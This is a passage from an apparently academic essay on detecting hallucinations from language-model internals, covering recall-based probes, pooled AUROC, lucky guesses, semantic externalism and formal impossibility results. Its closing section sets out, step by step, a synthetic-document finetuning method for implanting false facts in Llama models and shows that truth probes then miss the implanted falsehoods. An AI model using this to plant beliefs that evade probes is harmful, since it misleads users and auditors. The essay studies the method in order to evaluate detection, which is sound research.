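Cheang and colleagues tested the recall view by sorting errors according to how much they depend on the subject. They wrote 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth, using facts from the database Wikidata, and had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete them. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the subject's tokens and compared the model's probabilities for the next token before and after, $P$ and $Q$. They measured the change by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

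$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i Q_i \log \frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q).$$

Suppose only two answers are possible. If blocking attention cuts the probability of one answer from 0.9 to 0.1, the divergence is about 0.37, out of a maximum of 0.69. If it cuts the probability from 0.30 to 0.25, the divergence is about 0.002.

The threshold is the average divergence for correct answers. Wrong answers above it are called associated hallucinations, which depend strongly on what the model has stored about the subject. Wrong answers below it are called unassociated hallucinations. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about 16% of its errors were associated.

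The Chicago error is the paper's own example of an associated hallucination. The same association can also produce a true sentence about Obama's life in the city. (The paper's true sentence says that he studied in Chicago, which is a slip, since he taught there and studied elsewhere.)

They then trained probes to separate correct answers from one kind of error at a time, using 1,000 examples of each, and compared them with simpler measures. The AUROCs for LLaMA were:

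| What the detector uses | Unassociated | Associated |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

On Mistral, the probe on the last token scored 0.92 and 0.63. The popularity detector counts visits to a person's Wikipedia page and uses nothing from inside the model, yet it identifies unassociated hallucinations nearly as well as a probe does. We would expect this if the probe mostly picks up how much the model has learned about the person.

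At a threshold of 0.5, the detector for unassociated hallucinations caught 87% of them and wrongly flagged about 8% of correct answers. The detector for associated hallucinations caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers.

Training models to decline ran into the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions on which it had hallucinated and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had answered correctly. The model trained on unassociated hallucinations declined 82% of new questions of that kind, while the model trained on associated hallucinations declined only 33% of new questions of that kind. The model trained on unassociated hallucinations also declined 28% of the questions that produced associated hallucinations and 29.5% of those originally answered correctly. It had learned to decline when it had little to recall, which gave it no way to tell a mistaken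 association from a fact.

### Does the sorting produce the overlap?

Associated hallucinations are defined as errors that depend heavily on attention from the subject, so it is not surprising that they resemble correct answers in how much information flows from the subject. Cheang and colleagues acknowledged this and looked for similarities that their sorting method didn't guarantee.

They corrupted the activations at the subject and at the last token, and found that both mattered about as much for associated hallucinations as for correct answers. The subject activations were about the same size in these two groups, but up to 5% smaller for unassociated hallucinations. In layer 25, the last-token activations for unassociated hallucinations formed a separate cluster, while those for associated hallucinations were mixed in with the correct answers. On a measure of separation where 1 is best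 and 0 indicates overlap, the unassociated group scored 0.40 and the associated group 0.002.

Some of these checks are more independent than others. If an answer depends on information that attention carries from the name to the last token, corrupting either end of that route should also change the answer. The size of the subject's activations is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what attention later does with them, although the difference is small. The sorting may also favour confident errors, because a sharply peaked prediction can change more when attention is blocked. That would help explain why the answer's probability did no better than chance on them.

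The objection has less force against the probe results. Cheang and colleagues selected errors that rely heavily on the subject, which largely removed recall as a clue while the answers still differed in truth. If the activations contained a clear signal of truth, a probe trained on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 associated hallucinations should have detected it, but the best probe's AUROC was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72).

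A score of 0.69 is well above chance, so it would be too strong to say that the activations contain nothing about truth. But some of that score may come from recall. The associated hallucinations all lie above the average divergence for correct answers, while the correct answers lie on both sides of it, and a probe could use this difference. On the other hand, a probe on another layer might do better. Cheang and colleagues used last-token activations from the final layer, whereas the truth probes of Azaria and Mitchell and of Marks and Tegmark worked best nearer the middle. The tests also cover only two fairly small models and prompts that ask for a single fact.

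### What a pooled score hides

Most studies report one AUROC for all errors together, which can conceal a failure on associated hallucinations. Because the AUROC compares random errors with random correct answers, a single detector's pooled AUROC is a weighted average, where $w$ is the share of errors that are unassociated:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = w \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{unassociated}} + (1 - w) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{associated}}.$$

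Imagine a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 on unassociated hallucinations and 0.60 on associated ones. Its pooled score depends on the mix of errors, which Cheang and colleagues found to vary with the popularity of the subject:

| Questions | Unassociated, as a share of all answers | Associated, as a share of all answers | $w$ | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular subjects | 94% | 1% | 0.99 | 0.90 |
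| Whole set | 60% | 11% | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Most popular subjects | 34% | 14% | 0.71 | 0.81 |

A respectable pooled score of 0.85 can hide a weakness on one kind of error, because a detector that scored 0.85 on both kinds would get the same figure. Even for the most popular subjects, where almost three in ten errors are of the kind the detector is weak on, the pooled score falls by only 0.04. If people mostly ask chatbots about well-known subjects, a test full of obscure ones will overstate how well a detector works in use.

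Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, found a similar divide between errors that a model repeats and errors that vary when it answers the same question three times. Disagreement among the answers detected the varying errors with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.96, but the repeated ones with AUROCs of only 0.34 to 0.55. They note that this is largely circular, because they had used agreement to define the groups. When they kept the same groups but tried other measures, such as how much the full responses differed in wording or meaning, the gap in AUROC shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but remained in all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

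They also ran a stricter test on two diffusion models, which produce an answer by refining all of it over many steps. The detector used only the course of a single run, such as when each answer token became fixed. It detected repeated errors with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.79. These errors were still harder to detect than varying errors in all six tests, although the difference was statistically significant in only four.

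Repeated errors made up between 16% and 77% of the total, depending on the model and dataset, and the same question could produce a repeated error in one model and a varying one in another. Repeated errors do not necessarily come from recall. In one example, a model answered three times that Masahito Noto, a footballer, plays baseball. The model may have learned nothing about Noto and guessed from his Japanese-sounding name.

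Pooling can also make a detector look better than it is when some of the answers already express doubt. Kim and colleagues found that methods based on uncertainty scored highest on such answers, which they don't count as hallucinations, and in one test missed half of the confabulations. Among the uncertainty signals they compared, those taken from internal states detected confabulations best. This fits the recall view. Kim and colleagues call an error a confabulation only if no prompt they tried brings out the right answer, so in many of those cases the model probably has little to recall.

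### Signals in the answer itself

Recall may not be the only thing that probes detect. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined what probes rely on in 12 models, using four question sets. For example, in "What is the capital of South Carolina?", they kept all later tokens from attending to the key words "capital" and "South Carolina", then checked whether the probe's prediction about the answer changed.

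For some answers, the verdict changed. These tended to be about popular subjects, and the models got more of them right, so here the probe seems to depend on information that the question brings out. For other answers, more often about obscure subjects, the verdict stayed the same, and it usually survived even when Luo and colleagues deleted the question and ran the model on the answer alone. A verdict that doesn't need the question can't depend on whether the model recalled an answer to it, so it must rest on something in the answer's own text, perhaps how plausible the statement is.

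Probes could also predict from the original activations which of the two situations applied, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.93 in the three models reported. Luo and colleagues used these predictions to adjust how strongly the answer tokens draw on the question tokens. On Llama-3-8B, the adjustment raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.89 to 0.94 on the PopQA questions and from 0.70 to 0.79 on Natural Questions.

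So Cheang and colleagues' account of what probes measure is probably incomplete, and there is room to build better probes. But Luo and colleagues pooled their scores over all errors, so the scores could have come entirely from better detection of unassociated hallucinations. They don't show that any probe can recognise the Chicago error.

### Lucky guesses

A detector of recall also wouldn't quite be a detector of grounding. It would wrongly pass an associated hallucination, which draws on real information about the subject that doesn't support the claim. It would also pass falsehoods that the model had learned or that researchers had implanted by training, but so should a detector of grounding in the training data. Both detectors should flag lucky guesses, which aren't based on anything the model learned.

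Under the recall view, if a fact has left no trace in a model's weights, the model's activations can't indicate whether a guess about that fact is right, except by reflecting which answers are common in general. Lucky and unlucky guesses should therefore look the same internally. A probe that separates recalled truths from unassociated hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.93 should separate recalled truths from lucky guesses about equally well.

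None of the studies in this section tests that prediction directly. Cheang and colleagues treat every correct answer as recalled. To make lucky answers less likely, they ask for facts that are hard to guess, and leave out citizenship because it can often be inferred from a person's name. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of facts that models have learned but don't always state, likewise assumes that a model probably knows an answer if its most likely response is correct. Ferrando and colleagues concede that the model may have guessed correctly about some of the entities they class as "known".

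Cheang and colleagues may already have the data to test whether probes detect recall rather than correctness. Because their threshold is an average, some correct answers must fall below it. These answers would have counted as unassociated hallucinations if they had been wrong, and some could be lucky guesses. If their activations fell in the same cluster as those of the unassociated hallucinations, that would be good evidence that probes detect recall.

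Bronder's experiment with paired hidden completions did isolate luck. The visible prompt was the same whichever completion applied, so no detector limited to the model's internals could have told the lucky answers from the wrong ones. Bronder then used a program to check whether the visible evidence supported each answer and to fetch the missing table entry if it didn't. The program corrected all ten wrong answers and kept the eleven lucky ones, which now had support. But the answers depended on a table in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't involve recall from the weights.

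Saynova and colleagues come closest for facts learned in training. They point out that a model might complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has learned where she was born, or because her name sounds Swedish. They examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, which earlier researchers had used to work out where models store facts. As many as 510 of the answers may have come from such shortcuts. For 335 of these, the model's answer was still among its ten most likely completions when a word such as "he" or "it" replaced the name.

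They therefore built separate sets of recalled facts, shortcuts and guesses. An answer counted as a guess if it was among the model's top three for only one wording of the question, and as recalled if it was correct, appeared for at least five wordings, concerned a fairly popular subject and had no obvious shortcut. For each set, they corrupted the subject's tokens and then restored the model's original activations one place at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. The middle layers at the end of the subject's name mattered most for recalled facts, while the late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most for guesses. A mixture in which only a third of the examples were recalled facts still showed the pattern for recall, so pooling different kinds of answers can mislead studies of mechanisms as well as tests of detectors.

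Saynova and colleagues also trained a small classifier on these measurements to recognise the three sets and a fourth of ordinary text. It was right 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, against 25% by chance. This suggests that recall and guessing differ internally. But the recalled facts were all correct and about fairly popular subjects, while the guesses were about obscure ones and could be right or wrong. In one case, the model guessed that Haydn Bendall is from England and the reference answer was Essex, so the guess was correct but less specific. The classifier may have detected popularity or correctness as well as recall.

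A cleaner experiment would train a model on the birth months of some invented people, then ask it for the birth months of those people and of other invented people it had never encountered. About one in twelve of its guesses about the unfamiliar people would be right by luck. Researchers could then compare the model's internal states when it guessed correctly and when it recalled the month. Both sets of answers would be correct, and all the people would have been equally obscure before training.

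## The view that grounding is a relation to things outside the model

Even a probe that detected recall perfectly would not show whether the recalled information was correct or had since gone out of date. On the fourth view, this is because grounding is a relation between a claim and something outside the model, such as a record or a fact, so the model's internal state can contain at most signs of grounding.

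### The argument from duplicates

The simplest argument for this view compares two situations that are the same inside the model but different outside it:

1. A detector that reads only internal states is a function of those states, so it gives the same verdict whenever they are the same.
2. The model's weights and the text so far fix its internal states.
3. A claim can be true in one situation and false in another while the weights and the text stay the same.
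4. So the detector gives the same verdict in both situations, and in one of them it is wrong.

A detector that relies on repeated sampling may vary its verdict by chance, but this doesn't help. If it flags the false claim with probability 0.8, it flags the true one with the same probability. Its chance of error is then 0.2 on the false claim and 0.8 on the true one, and these add up to one for any detector.

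Disjunctivists and their opponents can both accept the argument, because it doesn't depend on whether the two situations involve one kind of mental state or two. The first two premises follow from how the software works. The third is easiest to see with a sentence that has recently become false.

### A sentence that became false

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. It was still unproved on 12 August 2026. Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that the company's model Claude had made progress only on a related problem. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then,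 dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the proof.

Suppose a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is published on 20 November 2026, and other people have checked it by the next day. In August, a researcher runs a model that finished training that summer on the sentence "No proof of the Riemann hypothesis is known", and a truth probe classifies the sentence as true. In December, the researcher repeats the test. The weights and the text are the same, so the activations and the classification are the same too, but the classification is now wrong. We could argue about whether the sentence became false when the proof was published or when it had been checked, but nothing inside the model changed on either day.

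Many chatbots receive the current date as part of the prompt, which would make the two texts different. A detector could reasonably use the date, for example by putting less trust in claims that nobody has yet done something as time passes. But the date shows the model only that time has passed. If Alpöge had not finished the proof until the following year, a model running in December would have had the same weights and the same date in its prompt as it did in reality, but the sentence would have been true.

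One could also reply, on philosophical grounds, that no claim changed from true to false. In August, the sentence meant that no proof was known in August, which is still true. In December, it meant that no proof was known in December, which is false. On this account, the sentence expresses a new claim each time someone uses it, as "It is raining" does.

This reply preserves the principle that a claim's truth never changes, but it doesn't help the detector, which still gets the same activations for two claims, one true and one false. Now the activations don't even determine which of the two claims the sentence makes. The reply also doesn't apply to the comparison between the real December and the imagined one, because the date is the same in both.

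The Riemann sentence shows that truth can vary while the internal state stays fixed. Whether grounding can vary in the same way depends on the source:

- **The fact itself.** In August, the sentence was grounded in the fact that nobody had a proof. By December there was no such fact for it to be grounded in, so grounding varied along with truth.
- **The training data.** The sentence was as well grounded in December as in August, because the model was still repeating what it had learned. Grounding could differ here only in the imaginary case of two training runs that end with the same weights.
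- **A text in the prompt.** No difference is possible, because the prompt is part of what the argument holds fixed. Whether a supplied document supports an answer, and whether the model would have answered differently without it, depend only on the document, the rest of the text and the weights.

So the argument gives no reason to doubt that a detector could recognise when a claim is grounded in a document in the prompt, although the document itself could be wrong.

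### Meaning and surroundings

The argument from duplicates requires only that truth depends on the world. Externalists about meaning also hold that what a claim is about depends on things outside the speaker. Hilary Putnam made the best-known case for this in 1975, and *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) retells it. On an imaginary planet called Twin Earth, the clear liquid in the oceans is XYZ, a different substance that looks and behaves just like H₂O. When someone on Earth and their double on Twin Earth both say "There is water in the ocean", the first is talking about H₂O and the second about XYZ, although nothing in their heads accounts for the difference.

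Tyler Burge argued that meaning depends on other speakers too. In Burge's example, a patient believes he has arthritis in his thigh. His belief is false because "arthritis" applies only to joints. If the patient had grown up in a community that also used the word for thigh pains, he could have had the same internal history and said something true.

Saul Kripke made a similar point about names. On his account, a name refers to someone through a chain of earlier uses that leads back to that person. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) gives the example of Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, when it was Kurt Gödel who proved it. If "Peano" referred to whoever best fits what Lucy has read, it would refer to Gödel, and her belief would be true. On Kripke's account it refers to Peano, so her belief is false.

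Kripke's account suggests that duplicates can occur in everyday use. Suppose two users ask a chatbot, in identical words, where Brenda Johnston was born. One means a colleague born in Portland, and the other means a neighbour born in Leeds. The chatbot has the same activations in both cases and answers, "Brenda Johnston was born in Portland." If the name in its answer refers to the person each user meant, the answer is true for the first user and false for the second.

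Not everyone agrees that a model's words refer to anything. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* points out that, for Kripke, a speaker who borrows a name from others must intend to use it as they do. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch accepts that current models have no mental states like ours but argues that their words can still inherit reference from the training data. This dispute matters less for detectors than it might seem, because readers of "Obama was born in Chicago" will take it to be about Obama and may come to believe something false, whether or not the model referred to him.

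*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) applies externalism to AI more generally. In its main example, an imaginary neural network called SmartCredit gives a loan applicant, Lucie, a score of 550. Lucie asks what makes this number a measure of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's roughly 150,000 connections, but she can't find the answer in them. With different training data, the same program could have ended up predicting people's political affiliation.

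Cappelen and Dever compare looking for meaning inside the network to looking for a dollar bill's value in its atoms. The bill is valuable because of how people use it, and Cappelen and Dever think that what a network's states represent likewise depends on its environment and the society around it. They allow that internal states also partly determine what is represented. They warn that philosophers built existing externalist theories around human beings, for instance by appealing to evolution, and need to make them more general before applying them to AI.

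The comparison to banknotes seems right about what makes a bill valuable, but a shop's scanner can still identify most genuine bills by their paper and ink. Externalism about meaning therefore doesn't settle how well a detector could identify grounded claims from a model's internals.

### Narrow content

Chalmers thinks researchers can interpret a model's internals even if externalism is true. He wants them to build "thought logging" systems, which would list what a model believes, aims at or considers likely as it runs. For example, a chess program's log might record the goal of winning and a 0.8 probability that a certain queen move will achieve it. If what a state represents depends on the environment, a log based only on the computation would be incomplete.

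Chalmers offers three ways around this problem. One is to give the interpreter facts about the environment as well, though it may be hard to know which ones matter. Another is to record only narrow content, the part of a state's content that depends on nothing outside the system. The third is a compromise that uses facts about the environment where they are available and relatively narrow descriptions elsewhere. For instance, the log could contain "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". This description applies on both Earth and Twin Earth, and it keeps nearly everything we would need to explain what someone does.

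We can treat the Riemann sentence the same way. Its narrow content is roughly that no proof is known now. This content is the same in August and December, just as the content of "around here" is the same on both planets, but "now" refers to a different date. An interpreter could read this content from the activations, perhaps along with the model's confidence, and then compare it with the news.

Narrow content could show what a model is claiming, but not whether the claim is true or has a source. That would still be useful to a fact-checker. But it is a long way off, because researchers don't have a complete theory of what gives an internal state its content. Chalmers describes thought logging as a long-term project.

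### Evidence tied to each claim

Bouyamourn (2023), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure*, gives a formal argument close to the argument from duplicates. Let $V_s$ assign "true" or "false" to each sentence in a possible state of the world $s$. A language model learns from a corpus $C$ and answers a prompt $P$, but $V_s$ is not among its inputs. With the corpus and prompt fixed, the probability it gives to an answer $x$ is therefore the same in every possible world:

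$$\hat f(x \mid C, P, V_s) = \hat f(x \mid C, P) \quad \text{for every } s.$$

The most probable answer may be true in one of these worlds and false in another, so its probability does not guarantee its truth. For example, Joe Biden won the 2020 US presidential election, but with some corpora and prompts the most probable sentence could be that Donald Trump won.

Bouyamourn also proves that a corpus containing only true sentences would not solve the problem. Models produce new sentences, which can resemble true ones and still be false. A model trained on accurate biographies could still place a real person in a plausible but wrong city.

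The proof shows only that models can produce falsehoods. It compares worlds that share a corpus, but a different world would usually have produced a different corpus. If Trump had won in 2020, newspapers would have reported it, and models would have learned it from them. The proof therefore rules out a guarantee of truth but allows a strong correlation between what a model says and what is true.

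Bouyamourn's remedy is to require evidence for each claim. A model is *faithful* if everything it states has the same meaning as something in its evidence, a condition called evidential closure. It is *factual* if the evidence is also correct. Bouyamourn outlines a procedure called Learn-Babble-Prune to achieve this:

1. **Learn.** The system collects a set of verified sentences, for example from an encyclopedia, and adds paraphrases of them.
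2. **Babble.** The language model generates a candidate answer.
3. **Prune.** The system prints the answer if it matches a sentence in the set, and otherwise prints "I don't know."

This procedure also changes the status of lucky guesses. If the model guesses a birthday and the encyclopedia confirms it, the model's own claim was ungrounded, but the complete system prints the date because of the encyclopedia. The lucky answer is kept and now has a source, much as in Bronder's experiment.

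The requirement is strict enough to exclude some valid inferences. If the evidence contains the sentences "Paris is larger than Lyon" and "Lyon is larger than Nice", the system would reject "Paris is larger than Nice" because it paraphrases neither sentence, even though it follows from them. Bouyamourn accepts that such a system could output only what it can verify, and that people in some fields disagree about what counts as evidence.

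### Correct examples and labelled errors

Bouyamourn's argument is about what a model can guarantee. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, instead ask what a detector can learn from examples. They describe a game between a detector and an adversary. They represent each possible world by the set of statements that are correct in it, and call that set a language. The adversary secretly chooses one language, $K$, from a list as the real one, and also chooses a set $G$ of statements that a language model produces. The model hallucinates if $G$ contains anything outside $K$.

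The adversary then reveals the correct statements one at a time. It may choose any order and repeat statements, but every statement in $K$ must eventually appear. After each one, the detector may check whether particular statements are in $G$, and must then guess whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds "in the limit" if all its guesses are right after some finite number of steps.

Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the game with numbers in place of statements. The first possible world contains all the multiples of 1, the second all the multiples of 2, and so on. Suppose the adversary chooses the even numbers as $K$. A model that produces the multiples of 4 does not hallucinate, because they are all even, but a model that produces the multiples of 3 does, because some of them, such as 3 and 9, are odd. The detector is given only a sequence such as 10, 4, 6, 2, and has to work out which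 numbers are allowed.

The paper states that no detector can succeed with this collection, but this is a slip. The smallest number in each world identifies that world and must eventually appear. A detector can assume that the correct numbers are the multiples of the smallest one it has seen, and check the model's output against them. Once the world's smallest number has appeared, the assumption is right from then on.

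One collection that defeats every detector contains the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, together with the set of all whole numbers. Suppose the model produces every whole number. It hallucinates if $K$ is one of the finite sets, but not if $K$ is the full set. The adversary shows the number 1 repeatedly until the detector guesses that the model hallucinates. The detector must eventually guess this, because $K$ might be {1}. The adversary then shows 2 until the detector makes the same guess again, then 3, and so on. Every whole number eventually appears, so $K$ is the full set and the detector has wrongly guessed that the model hallucinates infinitely many times.

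The general theorem is that detection from correct examples alone is possible for exactly those collections in which a learner could identify $K$ itself. Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 which collections these are. Each set $L_i$ in the collection must have a finite "tell-tale" $T_i$, a group of examples such that no set in the collection contains all of $T_i$ and also fits strictly inside $L_i$:

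$$T_i \subseteq L_i, \quad \text{and there is no } L_j \text{ with } T_i \subseteq L_j \subsetneq L_i.$$

The number 2 is a tell-tale for the even numbers. The set of all whole numbers has no tell-tale in the second collection, because any finite group of examples is also contained in one of the finite sets.

With labelled errors, a detector can succeed for any countable collection, meaning any that can be written as a numbered list. In this setting, the adversary has to go through every possible statement and label it correct or incorrect. The detector only has to check whether the model produces any statement labelled incorrect. If the model hallucinates, one of its false statements will eventually appear with its label.

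Karbasi and colleagues see this as support for training detectors on labelled errors, as Azaria and Mitchell did. The theorem fits that practice, but it is further from real detectors than it may look:

- The detector in the game sees only what the model produces. It has no access to activations, and there are no prompts. Karbasi and colleagues say that detection from correct examples is typically impossible "without additional assumptions or signals", and activations could be such a signal.
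- The verdict is about the model as a whole, not about a particular answer. The winning strategy with labels amounts to looking up known errors, and would not recognise a new one.
- The game sets no limit on how many examples the detector needs, and assumes that every label is right and that $K$ never changes. The Riemann sentence breaks the last assumption.
- The impossibility depends on one world's truths fitting inside another's. If every statement came with its negation, and exactly one of the two was correct in each world, this could not happen and correct examples would be enough. "Brenda Johnston was not born in Portland" would serve as a label for the opposite claim. But people rarely write such sentences down.

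The theorem therefore shows that correct examples alone are often not enough to identify incorrect ones, not that a probe on activations must fail. In practice, the labels for incorrect examples come from people or records outside the model.

### Thermometers and barometers

The best reply to the argument from duplicates is that a detector needs only a reliable correlate of grounding, not grounding itself. The correlate has to be something that is usually present when a claim is grounded and absent when it is not. Similarly, a thermometer can measure the temperature without detecting the sun and wind that make a day warm.

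In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein describe the philosopher Fred Dretske's definition, on which a state carries the information that something is so if, given certain background conditions, the state makes it certain. Other philosophers require only that the state make it more probable. Goldstein and Levinstein apply this idea to probes, arguing that if a probe can accurately predict a feature from activations alone, the activations carry information about it.

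Dennis Stampe gives the example of a barometer. A fall in air pressure changes the barometer's reading and also brings on a storm, so the reading is a good sign of the storm although neither causes the other. Similarly, Obama's birth in Honolulu led people to write about it, and their writing shaped a language model's weights. His birth there also makes the answer "Honolulu" true. The model's activations can therefore be a good sign that the answer is true without any direct contact with Hawaii.

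The argument from duplicates also applies to barometers. In a sealed cabin held at constant pressure, a barometer gives the same reading whether or not there is a storm outside. Barometers are still useful because people seldom keep them in such cabins. The argument shows that errors are possible, but how much this matters depends on how often duplicates occur.

We can make this precise. If $h$ stands for an internal state, no detector that reads only $h$ can have an error rate below

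$$\sum_h P(h) \, \min\{P(\text{true} \mid h),\, P(\text{false} \mid h)\}.$$

Suppose 900 out of 1,000 claims come from internal states that occur only with true claims or only with false ones, and the other 100 come from states that occur equally often with both. The best possible detector would get about 50 claims wrong, an accuracy of 95%. If 99 of the claims in the second group were true, it would get only one wrong. The argument from duplicates shows only that the minimum error rate is above zero if the same state ever occurs with both true and false claims, so experiments are needed to determine how much this matters in practice.

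*Grounding Probes* provides a recent example of a correlate that works. Its probe checks answers against a supplied passage and has an AUROC of 0.894. The probe doesn't depend much on answer length, which scores 0.664 alone, because it still scores 0.881 when only answers of similar length are compared. It has to be calibrated for each model, since a probe fitted to one model's activations doesn't work on another's. The task also favours the probe, because the source is a text that the user supplies rather than a fact in the outside world.

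Recall is a less dependable correlate because it also accompanies associated hallucinations. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states are not enough for reliable detection, and recommend combining them with fact-checking or a search for sources. Their conclusion is based on particular models and probes, so a better correlate might overturn it, though the argument from duplicates would still apply to that correlate.

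### What better probes cannot fix

Even a reliable correlate of grounding is not grounding itself, just as a falling barometer is not a storm. The difference matters in practice when one occurs without the other. Dretske's definition includes background conditions because every instrument depends on them. A thermometer in direct sunlight, for example, no longer shows the air temperature. One such condition for a truth probe is that nothing relevant to the claim has changed since the model was trained.

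When that condition fails, reading the activations more accurately doesn't help. A better probe could fix errors caused by the old one missing something in the internal state, but not errors that occur because a true claim and a false one share the same state. Correcting those requires new information from a document in the prompt, a search or further training. For the same reason, no score based only on internal states can guarantee that a particular claim about the outside world is true.

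Researchers also can't tell from internal states whether the correlate still works. People can check a thermometer in melting ice because they know what it should read there. Researchers need true answers to check a probe, just as they did to train it, and Chalmers points out that these are much harder to get for realistic subjects than for a board game such as Othello. A probe tested on the Riemann sentence would have given the same score on 19 November as on 22 November, and its users would have needed the news to know that it was now wrong.

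## Whether a false claim can have the same internal state as a true one

The Riemann sentence kept the same activations when its truth changed, but most sentences don't suddenly become false. The argument from duplicates matters in practice only if true and false claims often have similar activations. Researchers can test this by training a model to accept a false claim they chose and checking whether a probe can still distinguish it from true claims.

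In these experiments, researchers look for matched pairs of a true claim and a false one whose internal states are so similar that a probe can't separate them. The states can't be identical because different sentences never produce exactly the same activations.

### Training on synthetic documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, normally one at a time. One was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (about 230°C), when the usual temperature is 350°F (about 175°C). Their most successful method, training on synthetic documents, has three steps:

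1. They start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false fact is true. In the cake example, bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract.
2. A language model lists types of document that might mention the fact, such as news articles and textbooks, then writes and revises 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.
3. They mix these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train the model to predict the text, much as in its original training. The web pages make the model less likely to bring up cakes in unrelated conversations.

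Slocum and colleagues then checked whether the models did more than repeat the claim. They had the cake model write code for a smart oven and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, since both depend on the baking temperature. Qwen3-32B, which generates reasoning before it answers, wrote that 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F. The models also still asserted most of the implanted claims after a four-turn debate with a second model that argued against them.

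They sorted the false facts into four classes by plausibility:

| Class | Example of an implanted falsehood | What the model had already learned |
|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | Assad's forces crushed an uprising in Syria in December 2024. (His regime fell.) | Nothing about the event |
| Before the cutoff | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022. (They voted against doing so.) | Reports that contradict the claim |
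| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. | Background knowledge that conflicts with the claim on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. | Basic knowledge that plainly contradicts the claim |

The cake claim belongs to the egregious class, which was the hardest to implant firmly. For example, the model trained on the false law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

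### Truth probes on implanted falsehoods

Slocum and colleagues first trained an ordinary truth probe, a logistic regression on activations from layer 35 of the altered Llama model. They trained it on 200 statements that placed something in the right or wrong category, such as one about whether a Colombian airline is a company. None of the statements concerned the implanted facts. They then applied the probe to pairs of answers to multiple-choice questions, one matching the implanted claim and one matching the truth.

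They count a pair only if the probe classifies the implanted answer as true and the correct answer as false. A probe that labelled each answer at random would do this for a quarter of the pairs.

The probe reversed truth and falsehood for most of the facts, except the most egregious ones. Training had made the false claims resemble truths and the truths they displaced resemble falsehoods. This fits a suggestion in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) that truth probes may capture a model's judgement of what is true, which can differ from the facts.

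But the same probe also classified the false fact as true when Slocum and colleagues put a persuasive argument for it in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Models prompted this way often abandoned the claim when challenged, so a "true" reading doesn't show that a model has learned a claim thoroughly. It may show only that the claim fits the text the model has just processed.

### A probe trained to find the difference

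A probe trained on airlines and plants might miss a difference that another probe could find, so Slocum and colleagues ran a second experiment that gave the probe examples of implanted falsehoods. They used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones by the same method. They also included 20 facts they had not implanted.

Each probe was trained on layer 15 to separate true statements from false ones on 59 of the topics, then tested on the one left out. A probe can succeed on the Syrian uprising only if the direction it learned from the other topics also separates true statements from false ones about the uprising.

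These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but they missed all of those dated after the training cutoff and three of the five dated before it.

The failure on events after the cutoff is what we would expect from the argument from duplicates. If Assad's forces had crushed the uprising and someone had trained the same model on the same documents, the weights and activations would have been the same, but the claim would have been true. A probe could still do better than chance if false claims were usually less plausible than true ones. But here the false versions seemed more likely, because Slocum and colleagues had chosen surprising real events.

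The three misses before the cutoff are more informative because the model's original training data presumably included accurate reports of those events, so the model had once learned something that conflicted with the false claims. The probe couldn't use any remnant of that learning. The class contained only five facts, so we can't say how common such cases are.

### Why the true implanted facts matter

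The 20 true implanted facts serve as a control. Synthetic documents have their own style, and training on them may leave a pattern in the activations for any claim they support. A probe could then flag a false claim by detecting this pattern rather than the claim's falsity. The true implanted facts should produce the same pattern, so a probe that relied on it would wrongly classify them as false.

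Slocum and colleagues tested this by leaving out the true implanted facts. The probes got better at detecting falsehoods dated before the cutoff, although they still often classified two of the five as true. The probes were therefore partly detecting the training method. They still failed to detect the falsehoods dated after the cutoff, even though they could now use any trace of the synthetic documents.

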